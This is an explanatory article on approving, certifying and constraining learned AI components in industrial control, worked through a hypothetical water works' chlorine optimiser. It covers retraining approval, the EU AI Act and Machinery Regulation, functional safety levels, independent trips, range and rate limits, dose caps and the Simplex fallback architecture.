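The works could forbid the model to learn in service. The running model would then always be the one the works had approved, and a fingerprint check would be enough to prove it. But the model would become steadily less suitable as the process changed, so the ban wouldn't guarantee constant performance, though it is easy to assume it would. A ban makes most sense if the process is very stable, or if the works is willing to retire the model once conditions change.

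Re-approving each retrained model deals with drift and keeps a person in charge of every change. This fits the joint principles, in which CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. If each review took two working days, monthly retraining would use about a tenth of one engineer's year. That may be too much for a small plant, and an engineer who has approved 11 good models may not check the twelfth carefully. Slow reviews are also a problem because the old model keeps running in the meantime.

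Urgency is rarely a good reason to skip the review. CIP-010-5 lets grid operators authorise emergency changes after making them, since waiting could endanger the grid. But a waterworks that had to change reservoirs overnight could turn off the optimiser and hold a fixed, cautious setpoint until an engineer had tested a new model.

The remaining option is to approve a bounded set of changes in advance. Grid operators will be able to do something like this under the new standard, because the evidence of authorisation that NERC accepts includes records authorising a system to automate changes. The EU AI Act has a more developed version for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment (the check that they meet the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment,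 and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples.

Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, applies this to systems that keep learning in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The optimiser's vendor might document that the weights will change with new plant data, but that the setpoint in each of 200 reference situations will stay within 0.1 mg/L of the approved model's. It might add that the setpoint will never fall below 1.2 mg/L when the water is warmer than 22 °C. The software would test every update against these limits and discard any that broke them.

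Such a plan would stop the gradual slide of 0.48 mg/L, because it compares each update with the approved model rather than the previous update. It could also help reveal drift. If the optimiser had readings from the far end of the network, it would learn to raise the chlorine dose as deposits built up, and would soon reach the 0.1 limit. The rejected updates would then give an engineer an event to review.

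The plan depends on the vendor's foresight, though. Limits tested in 200 reference situations do not guarantee sensible behaviour in the next one. Since the vendor assesses its own compliance, it decides both how much freedom the plan allows and whether the plan is adequate. The works should probably ask to see the limits before it buys.

It is also unclear which updates the exemption covers. The recital describes continued learning as the system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That clearly covers an optimiser that adjusts its own weights. It may not cover a model that a vendor's staff retrain each month and send out as a file, though the vendor could still argue that the general definition excludes the retraining because it was planned in the first assessment. A working group of companies that adopted the Act early calls that definition vague in artificialintelligenceact.eu's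 *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. The group was writing mainly about general-purpose models, but the same wording applies to a chlorine optimiser.

The works could also face new duties if it retrained the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that companies other than the original provider may modify a system, and that a change of use can move it into the high-risk class. Under the Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. A works that retrained the optimiser on its own records, outside the vendor's plan, might therefore have to produce the technical documentation it had expected from the vendor.

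Re-approving each retrained model seems best for the chlorine optimiser. Pipes and demand change over months, so learning every 15 minutes would bring too little benefit to justify the loss of control. Advance approval makes more sense when a process changes faster than an engineer can review retrained models, provided plant staff can define beforehand which changes are safe.

### The comparison with self-tuning controllers

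Control engineers might reply that they have worked with adaptive software for decades. A self-tuning controller uses its recent readings to estimate how the process responds, then recalculates the constants in its control rule. In the chlorine loop, it might detect that a worn pump now adds less chlorine for the same command, and raise Kp, the proportional constant in the PID formula, to compensate. The engineer allows Kp to vary between, say, 0.5 and 2, and checks the loop across that range before commissioning. Engineers don't file a change request when Kp moves from 1.1 to 1.2, because the original approval covered the range.

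Some suppliers take a similar view of machine learning. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing based on research by Tim Roxey with a working group of control-system suppliers, describes machine-learning algorithms that adjust with use as potentially deterministic and largely verifiable. It would let machine learning act autonomously even in the most critical applications, and keep a human in charge of generative AI in all but the least critical ones. ISA published the briefing but not as an official position, and the suppliers have AI products to sell.

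Their argument is sound for a fixed model that always gives the same output for the same input, but much weaker for one that keeps learning. The optimiser might respond to identical readings with 1.3 mg/L on Monday and 1.1 mg/L on Friday, so a test on Monday doesn't cover Friday's behaviour. An engineer with a full history of the updates could reproduce the Friday result, but only after the optimiser had sent it. A deterministic model can also be wrong. In one of the briefing's fictional examples, a machine-learning forecast leads an operator to allow too much electric-car charging, which overloads part of the grid.

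*Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026) is more cautious. It accepts ISA/IEC 62443 as the foundation but calls for further evidence that an AI function still works as conditions, data and supplier components change. The article comes from Palindrome Technologies, a security testing firm that would gain business from more testing, but the heatwave and the pipe deposits both support its argument.

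An engineer can approve a range for an optimiser and enforce it, as with a self-tuning controller, but the range is harder to choose. A PID rule has three constants with known effects, and an engineer can calculate or test what happens at different values. An optimiser may have thousands of weights with no individual meaning, so limiting them would be of little use. The works has to limit the output instead, but the heatwave showed that a setpoint can be safe on one day and harmful on another.

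A self-tuning controller and the optimiser also learn from different feedback. The controller adjusts how the pump reaches a target, and the outlet sensor shows within minutes whether it succeeded. The optimiser chooses the target, and the consequences of that choice appear hours later at the far end of the network, where the works may have no sensor.

When a process is steady for a long time, its readings contain little information about how it would respond to a disturbance. A self-tuning controller's estimates can then drift, and it may react badly when a disturbance arrives. Engineers often prevent this by pausing the adaptation until the readings are informative again. A continuously learning optimiser could have the same problem on a longer timescale. Nine mild months would contain almost no data about heatwaves, and training on them might overwrite what the optimiser had learned from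 the last one.

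## Why security approval is not safety approval

Suppose the water works passes an ISA/IEC 62443 assessment with the optimiser connected, and an engineer reviews every new version of the model. The works then has good evidence that an intruder would struggle to take over the optimiser, but much less evidence that the town's water will stay safe if the optimiser makes a mistake on its own.

Such mistakes fall under functional safety, which concerns whether protective systems work when needed and has its own standards and assessors. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. A safety assessor would want to know how often the valve will fail to open, while a security assessor would look at who could keep it shut.

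### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, including their software. IEC 61511 applies it to process plants, and other standards apply it to machinery and nuclear power. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.

The 62443 security levels also run from 1 to 4, so they are easily confused with SILs. A security level describes the attacker that equipment should withstand, while a SIL describes how often a function may fail. A well-defended controller could still break down every month, and a very reliable one could accept commands from any laptop on the network.

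The measure of failure depends on how often the function has to act. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, sets the threshold at once a year. Engineers estimate the probability that the function fails when needed if it acts less often than that (low-demand mode), and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often (high-demand or continuous mode). A car's airbag operates in low-demand mode and its brakes in high-demand mode. The table combines the bands in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) with those on a poster by PR electronics, an instrument maker.

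| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the invented treatment works has a high-chlorine trip, a separate device that stops the dosing pump if chlorine at the outlet passes 2.5 mg/L. If the trip fails one time in 50 when it is needed, its probability of failure on demand is 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band and gives a risk reduction factor of 50. The SIL applies to the whole function, including the sensor, the logic and the switch that cuts the pump's power, so a vendor can't establish it by certifying one part.

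### What testing can prove

An operator might hope to establish a failure rate simply by running the equipment and counting failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, the operator must run the system without a failure for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting that chance, e^(−λT), to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ, which is about three million hours, or 342 years. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. For the upper limit of SIL 4, the test would take about 34,000 years without a failure.

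The operator could run 100 copies at once and finish in less than three and a half years. This is much less reasonable for copies of one model, which would all make the same error in the same weather, than for relays, which wear out separately.

Simulation looks more promising, because a computer could work through three million hours of operation, or 12 million of the optimiser's setpoints, fairly quickly. But the result would hold only for the simulated water works. If the simulator's designers had underestimated how fast chlorine decays in hot pipes, the optimiser could pass all 12 million trials and still underdose the town's water.

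Retraining makes the problem worse because evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. A model that the vendor replaces every month runs for only about 730 hours. Even if it processed a full year of records without a failure, the lowest failure rate that test could support would be 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 34 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

Low-demand functions are easier to test because engineers can create the demands themselves. By the same reasoning, 29 successes in a row show a failure probability below 0.1, and 299 show one below 0.01. For the chlorine trip, each test could simply feed the device a false high reading. But a learned model's test cases would need to cover the conditions it might face, and nobody can be sure they have thought of them all.

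### Evidence from design and process

Testing alone can't support the stricter levels, so IEC 61508 also requires evidence about how people specified, designed, built and maintained the system. IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance. A systematic fault has no useful failure rate because it appears whenever its triggering conditions occur.

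IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. In 44% of them the primary cause was the specification, in 20% it was changes after commissioning, and in 15% it was design and implementation. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but most of the faults were in place before the equipment entered service.

An engineer can specify the chlorine trip in one sentence: stop the pump if the reading stays above 2.5 mg/L for ten seconds. A reviewer can find the code that does this, and a tester can check each condition. A learned component can't be traced from specification to code and tests in this way. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains why; its text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

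The training data takes the place of a specification. No sentence states what the optimiser should do in a heatwave, so a reviewer has nothing to compare its behaviour with. Correcting one behaviour can also change others. If the vendor adds hot-day records to the training data to correct the underdosing, the retrained network may choose different setpoints on cold days too. Testers of ordinary software can check that they have run every branch of a program, but a network's calculations don't correspond to parts of the problem as branches do, so running all of them proves little.

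Developers of learned components can offer some evidence of safety, including records of data quality, test results and the reasons for their design choices. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method for organizing this evidence into an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method makes gaps in the evidence easier to find, but a year of good results is still too little to establish a failure rate of one in a million per hour.

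### Classes and levels in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by how well engineers can verify it and by what it does in the plant. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to fill gaps in those standards, and Class III technology has gaps that no known methods can fill.

One product may fall into several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III. A simple formula can also be Class I if an engineer has chosen and understands its constants, which is another reason to consider a fixed rule instead of the optimiser.

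| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide automatically | A model that decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that checks the trip's sensor for wear |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A language model that drafts the trip's program |
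| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | An optimiser whose setpoints change how often the trip acts |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated so that it has no effect | A model that forecasts chemical purchases |

The report's example scheme offers no adequate set of measures for Class III technology at levels A1 to C, and it limits those levels to models that learn only during development. A continuously learning optimiser would therefore have to be at level D, where the works can show that nothing the optimiser does affects the trip.

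ISO and IEC accept ISA/IEC 62443 and similar security standards for protecting against inputs that break software, such as a message that overflows a memory buffer. But they consider existing standards for non-AI systems insufficient for inputs that lead a model to a wrong answer while its software runs normally.

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, objected to the draft scheme because it left out the actual risk of the whole system. A model that shuts down a garden fountain and one that shuts down a chemical reactor could both be A1. KAN also reported disagreement over defining the classes by compliance with functional safety standards, because those standards don't yet address AI. An operator would still need an ordinary risk assessment to decide how much evidence is enough.

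A successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part will contain requirements, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* (2024), which would make it more useful to an assessor than TR 5469, an informative report. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. According to the proposal, the series will also discuss how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Comments on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* (2026). A committee draft is an early version, so its text can still change considerably.

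### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets binding rules for some learned safety functions. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive (van der Zwaan, 2026).

Suppose the works moves chlorine drums with a motorised hoist, and a learned camera system stops the hoist when someone walks underneath. If its maker sells the camera system separately, it is a safety component, a category that expressly includes software. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess the component if it uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to a hoist with such a system built in.

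The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on its safety decisions, and the law requires this data to be kept for one year. The machine may keep learning in service, but its design must prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, so the manufacturer must know in advance which changes are dangerous.

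The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company that would gain business from a broad definition, thinks the term covers most machine-learning components, including those that stopped learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. The text gives this reading mixed support. A rule about hazards that develop over a machine's life makes most sense for behaviour that keeps changing, but a model that has stopped learning is just as hard to review as one that still learns. A manufacturer that skips the outside assessment because its model no longer learns therefore takes a legal risk.

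The law is stricter on the hoist's camera than on the chlorine optimiser, even though the optimiser may affect a whole town. The AI Act lets providers of critical infrastructure systems assess their own systems, and a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrows the definition of a safety component. Under recital 7 of the amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation don't qualify. The optimiser seemed to fall within the old definition because its failure could endanger health. A vendor that sells it purely to save chlorine now has a strong argument that it isn't a safety component, even though its failure would be just as dangerous to the town.

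According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment also adopted the later dates that the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems. It moves the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, where the Commission has to add them. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives August 2028 as the expected date for these additions. They must reflect the AI Act's main duties, including those on data and incident reporting, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes. The hoist's maker may therefore have to follow the new Regulation for up to a year and a half before it contains all of its AI requirements.

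### Language models and safety decisions

In the joint principles, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because they may be unreliable and invent plausible but false information.

The agencies' phrase "almost certainly" leaves room for an exception, but they don't describe the evidence that would justify one. Even if a language model passed 299 staged tests in a row, the result would still depend on how the testers had worded the situations. A simpler objection is that most trips only compare a measurement with a limit, which a small, cheap device does in a fraction of a second with the same answer every time.

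It is less clear whether the agencies' statement applies to using a language model to draft the trip's program, a use that TR 5469 would place at level B1. This use is easier to defend because the result is ordinary code that an engineer can check line by line. However, if the same model drafts both the controller's program and the trip's, it may misread the chlorine sensor's data sheet the same way both times.

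### Keeping protection separate

The usual answer to these difficulties is to let AI run the process but keep it out of the protective system. The optimiser can then be opaque, because the trip contains no AI and stops the pump if something goes wrong. HSE expects protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and prefers simple technology. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a related arrangement for cars, in which a simple, verified monitor checks a complex AI component and moves the car to a safe state if the component fails.

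This is a good design, and the works should certainly keep its trip free of AI. But the protection it gives depends on how often the plant needs it. The frequency of an overdose is roughly

overdoses per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If the chlorine rises to the trip's limit once in ten years, and the trip fails one time in 50, the town gets an overdose once in 500 years. Suppose the optimiser then holds the chlorine closer to 1.8 mg/L and changes the setpoint more sharply, so that overshoots reach the limit once a year. The town now gets an overdose once in 50 years, although nobody has altered the trip and its SIL 1 certificate is still valid. To get back to once in 500 years, the works would need a trip that fails one time in 500, which means SIL 2. If demands come more than once a year, the low-demand figures no longer apply.

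HSE's guidance says that where a control system's failures can raise the demand rate, the designer should have considered how and how often it fails, even if it isn't a safety system. For a control system outside the safety regime, HSE doesn't allow a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. A works that assumes one demand in ten years is already close to that limit. For an ordinary PID loop, it can draw on decades of experience with similar loops, but for a new optimiser it would need 34 years of testing without a failure to support a claim at the limit.

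Separation also fails if the control system and the trip share a sensor. Suppose both use one chlorine sensor, and a fault makes it read low. The PLC adds more chlorine to correct the apparent shortage, but the trip does not activate because it receives a normal reading. The same fault creates the need for the trip and disables it, so a fault that occurs once in 20 years causes an overdose once in 20 years. If the trip had a separate sensor that failed independently, an overdose would occur once in 1,000 years.

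Engineers knew the risk of shared sensors long before machine learning, but learned components make sharing more tempting because more inputs often make a model more accurate, and the trip's own sensor is an obvious one to add. Even if the feed is one-way, so that the optimiser cannot interfere with the trip, a single false reading can mislead both. HSE advises defining how the systems remain independent wherever they share components, power supplies or maintenance staff.

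A separate trip also guards only against the hazards in its specification. The chlorine trip would not prevent underdosing at the heatwave setpoint of 0.8 mg/L, and stopping the pump would make the underdosing worse. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, which has to keep operating. Protection against underdosing is active, so it needs a working pump, electricity and chlorine. The works could install a second dosing system that starts when chlorine is low, but it would cost more than a switch and have more ways to fail. A limit on the setpoint would be cheaper.

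### How learned components can improve safety

The demand equation also gives the best argument for using AI. Suppose a model detects from small changes in the pump's response that a valve is starting to stick, and a technician repairs it before the chlorine level rises. If such warnings cut demands on the trip from one every ten years to one every 20, overdoses fall from one every 500 years to one every 1,000. If the model misses a fault, the trip can still prevent an overdose. TR 5469 allows this use at level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk and whose failure isn't critical.

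HSE treats ordinary alarms similarly. They aren't normally safety systems, but they help operators act before a protection system has to. HSE assumes that, in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and at best one time in 100. A model that warns operators earlier could help, if it doesn't overwhelm them with false alarms. But once a plant claims that an alarm and its operator together fail less than one time in ten, the combination becomes a safety system and needs a SIL.

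Learned components may also detect hazards that conventional instruments can't. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, reports that railways don't currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, where a miss can kill, because these tasks require a high safety integrity level (SIL). That reason is sensible if the AI would replace proven protection, but weaker where the alternative is no detection at all. A camera that misses one person in 50 shouldn't be the only safeguard under a chlorine hoist, but it could prevent injuries at a works that now relies on a painted warning.

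These gains last only if the plant keeps its other protections and its safety margins. A plant that used the sticking-valve model to justify running closer to the chlorine limit could easily raise demands on the trip back to one every ten years, and would then depend on the model to keep them from becoming more frequent.

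## Limits on what an AI tool may do to a physical process

A scope limit restricts which actions a learned component can take and how large and fast they can be. It applies to every command the component sends, whereas a trip acts only when the process is close to danger. The limit has to be enforced outside the component, for example in the PLC or in a gateway in front of it, so that a faulty or hijacked model can't switch it off.

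The argument for scope limits has five premises:

1. A learned component will sometimes be wrong or compromised.
2. Tests before use cannot find every such case.
3. Some physical effects are irreversible.
4. A simple check outside the component can bound the effect.
5. The bound costs less than the harm it avoids.

If these hold, a plant should put such a check between a learned component and any process it could harm. Few engineers would deny that models make mistakes, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a simple check can stop the mistakes that matter and how much of the model's benefit the check takes away.

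### Errors, tests and lasting damage

A model needs limits even if it has run well so far. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller ran a distillation column for almost a year without a problem, according to its maker, Yokogawa (2023). But one good year is weak evidence of reliability, because a controller that fails three times a year on average still has a 5% chance of a year without failures. Operators also make mistakes, perhaps more often than the model. That is a reason to limit them as well, and control systems already check the values they type. The model still needs limits, because an intruder could mislead it with false readings however accurate it is.

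Testing a small model completely would not show engineers which of its setpoints are wrong. The chlorine optimiser takes in three readings. Dividing each into 100 steps gives a million combinations, which a computer could run in minutes. Engineers would then know almost every setpoint the model can produce, but whether a setpoint is wrong depends on the water and the pipes. If they had a rule that picked out the bad setpoints, the works could install it as a permanent check, which would keep working after the vendor retrained the model. Larger models have too many input combinations to test completely. One cooling controller described below has 62 inputs, which at 100 steps each gives 10¹²⁴ combinations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that no design, test or proof completed before use can guarantee that a learned system will meet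 only the situations its developers anticipated.

Some wrong commands cause irreversible harm. A waterworks can't recall water that people have already drunk, and a refinery can't undo a ruptured vessel. Many other wrong commands do little damage if someone corrects them soon. A server room that gets slightly too warm cools down again, and the optimiser can replace a bad setpoint 15 minutes later. The premise requires only that some harm be irreversible. This difference also suggests how strict a limit should be, since a plant can safely give a model more freedom over a ventilation fan than over a chemical dose.

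### One-way data and permitted actions

The strictest limit is one-way data export, which sends readings out of the plant and lets nothing back in, so the model has no way to act on the process. A hardware version, often called a data diode, uses an optical link with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. For data going to business networks, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfers through audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores between the two networks.

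The push-based designs that the agencies prefer are weaker than a data diode if they use an ordinary network connection, because the receiving server can still reply. If software in the plant acts on something in the reply, the AI can affect the plant even though it never opens a connection.

The drawback of one-way export is that someone has to carry out the model's advice. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a model that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators found the recommendations useful but too laborious to implement, and asked for the same savings without the manual work. The companies then let the model control the cooling directly.

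A model that acts needs a list of permitted actions. For the chlorine optimiser, the only one is writing a single setpoint. Designers can leave an action off the list even if the model might use it well. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested on two sites' chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions.) The engineers didn't let the model choose the order in which chillers start, because the effects of that choice last for weeks. They also used fixed rules to decide how many chillers to run.

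A list of permitted actions gives little protection if it includes one as broad as installing control programs. Liu and colleagues mention constraining the actions of agents with this permission and formally verifying the programs as possible solutions, but they consider the problem unsolved. Until someone solves it, a plant could keep its limits on a separate controller that the agent is not permitted to program.

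### Range limits and rate limits

According to Help Net Security, Hoffman's report on the 2026 SANS survey recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do for operators' entries. It adds four checks between the AI and the controller:

- reject values outside the equipment's limits
- cap how fast values can change
- flag anything outside the normal operating range
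- have a person sign off safety-related changes.

An attacker who compromises the path from the AI tool to the process could push a setpoint beyond what the equipment can handle, or change it so fast that the process shuts down.

The water works has to base its dosing range on how much chlorine it takes to disinfect the water and how much people can safely drink. The limits on an equipment data sheet would not protect its customers. The dosing pump and pipes might handle 10 mg/L of chlorine without damage, but nobody should drink water with that much in it.

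Suppose the setpoint is 1.2 mg/L and the optimiser asks for 2.6. One design rejects the request and keeps 1.2. Another clips it, meaning that it substitutes the nearest value the limits allow. With a permitted range of 0.8 to 1.8 mg/L and a step limit of 0.1 mg/L per 15 minutes, the clipping rule is

new setpoint = min(1.8, s + 0.1, max(0.8, s − 0.1, m))

where s is the current setpoint and m is the model's request. Here the inner part gives max(0.8, 1.1, 2.6) = 2.6, and the whole rule gives min(1.8, 1.3, 2.6) = 1.3 mg/L. If the model keeps asking for 2.6, the setpoint rises by 0.1 at each update. It reaches 1.8 mg/L at the sixth, 90 minutes after the last normal setpoint, and stays there.

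Clipping is appropriate when the model is right about the direction of a change and wrong only about its size. A request of 1.82 mg/L may reflect a small error in the model, so clipping it is reasonable. A request of 2.6 mg/L is more likely to come from a broken model or an intruder, and clipping would let either one raise the setpoint to the permitted maximum within an hour and a half. Rejecting the request avoids this but keeps the old setpoint, which may no longer suit the water. A sensible compromise would be to clip requests up to, say, 1.9 mg/L, reject anything higher, and switch to a fixed setpoint after three rejections in a row.

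The works needs both kinds of limit. Without the step limit, the optimiser could jump from 0.8 to 1.8 mg/L in one update. Without the range limit, steps of 0.1 mg/L could add up to a rise of 9.6 mg/L in a day. The step limit also delays justified changes. A rise from 1.2 to 1.66 mg/L would take five updates, but that delay matters little when the water needs 12 hours to reach the farthest homes.

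Engineers can know enough to write these checks and still need the model, because ruling out bad setpoints takes less knowledge than choosing the best one. An engineer can be sure that 2.6 is too high without knowing whether 1.2 or 1.3 would save more chlorine.

The premise that a simple check can limit the effect is harder to defend in the heatwave example, because 0.8 mg/L is within the allowed range. The step limit would only spread the fall from 1.2 mg/L over an hour. Preventing that fall would require a higher minimum for warm water. This check is still simple, but someone has to foresee the need for it, and it depends on a thermometer that could be wrong.

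Even on ordinary days, an optimiser that the vendor trained to save chlorine may run at the lowest value the check allows. The works should therefore choose a minimum at which it would be willing to run continuously.

### When the chlorine sensor reads low

Range and rate limits apply to the setpoint, so the level in the drinking water can still leave the permitted range if a sensor is wrong. Suppose the outlet sensor develops a fault and reads 0.8 mg/L too low. The optimiser sends a setpoint of 1.2 mg/L, which passes every check. The PLC runs the pump faster until the sensor reads 1.2 mg/L, and by then the true level is 2.0 mg/L. That is above the permitted range but below the trip's threshold of 2.5 mg/L, so the trip wouldn't act even if it had its own sensor.

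A stuck sensor is worse, because if it reads 1.1 mg/L whatever the pump does, the error never disappears and the integral term in the PID formula keeps growing until the pump runs at full speed. Luo and colleagues found temperature sensors that had drifted out of calibration and sensors stuck on one value at their sites. Their model learned to compensate for some of the miscalibration. The chlorine optimiser couldn't do this reliably, because the PLC acts on the sensor's reading whatever the optimiser has learned.

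The works therefore needs a limit on the dose, the amount of chlorine the pump adds to each litre:

dose = chlorine feed rate ÷ water flow

Suppose 500,000 litres an hour pass through the works, and the water uses up 0.4 mg/L of chlorine before it reaches the outlet. Holding 1.2 mg/L there takes a dose of 1.6 mg/L, or 0.8 kg of chlorine an hour. If the sensor reads 0.8 mg/L low, the dose rises to 2.4 mg/L, or 1.2 kg an hour. If the PLC capped the dose at 2.2 mg/L, the pump could deliver at most 1.1 kg an hour, and the true level would rise no higher than 1.8 mg/L, the top of the permitted range. A minimum dose of 1.2 mg/L would keep the level from falling below 0.8 mg/L if the sensor read high.

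The dose limit works because it depends on the pump and the flow meter instead of the chlorine sensor, but if the flow meter read double, the cap would allow double the dose. The works could guard against this by fitting a pump that physically can't deliver more than 1.5 kg an hour, which at this flow is 3 mg/L. The cap could also be too low. If heavy rain muddied the source water so that it used up 1.5 mg/L of chlorine, the 2.2 mg/L cap would leave only 0.7 mg/L at the outlet. An operator would then have to raise the cap, so the PLC should trigger an alarm whenever the dose reaches it.

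### A simple controller that takes over

Unlike clipping, the Simplex architecture takes control away from the model when the process approaches a dangerous state. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, traces the pattern to Sha in 2001 and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers try new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering those systems.

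The architecture has three parts. A high-performance controller, here the optimiser, normally runs the process but has no guarantee of safety. A safe controller, such as the PLC holding a fixed setpoint of 1.2 mg/L, performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A monitor selects which of the two is in control.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose the works wants to keep chlorine at the outlet below the trip's 2.5 mg/L. If the level can rise by at most 0.05 mg/L a minute, and a change at the pump takes six minutes to reach the outlet, the level could rise another 0.3 mg/L after the switch. So the monitor must act at or below

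2.5 − (0.05 × 6) = 2.2 mg/L

Most processes have several variables that affect each other, so a single number isn't enough. Engineers instead estimate the safe controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it will reliably bring the process back to normal. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a motor balances upright, using a mathematical method that never overestimates the region. For a small rover, whose surroundings are hard to describe in equations, they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both experiments the fallback prevented faults by the learned component.

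A cautious estimate reduces the model's freedom. If the works could show only that the delay was under 12 minutes, the monitor would have to switch at 1.9 mg/L, barely above the permitted range, and small overshoots would repeatedly interrupt the optimiser. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give the learned controller more freedom by preparing several safe controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. Their system, designed for mobile robots, stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

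Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers may make a process unstable. One remedy is to use different thresholds for leaving the optimiser and returning to it. For example, the works might switch to the fixed setpoint when the concentration reaches 2.2 mg/L, and return to the optimiser only after the concentration has stayed below 1.6 mg/L for an hour.

The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If it relies on the outlet sensor that reads 0.8 mg/L low, it will register 1.4 mg/L when the true level is 2.2 and leave the optimiser in control. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends pairing different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because copies of one design tend to fail together. *GURU* describes the same concern in nuclear plants, where diverse designs are the established defence against faults shared by identical software. At the water works, the monitor could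 check the dose as well as the chlorine reading.

### Learned controllers in real plants

The Yokkaichi controller sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control couldn't manage the valves, so operators had moved them by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains how the company and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, introduced the controller. The model first learned on a simulator, then operators entered its outputs by hand, and finally it controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. It is meant to keep the liquid within 5% of the target level. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and staff can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. During the 35 days, several operators phoned to ask whether to switch back, because the AI moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

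Google's system sends new cooling instructions every five minutes. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints the operators have defined. The local control system then applies its own constraints. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system moves smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also return to conventional rules at any time.

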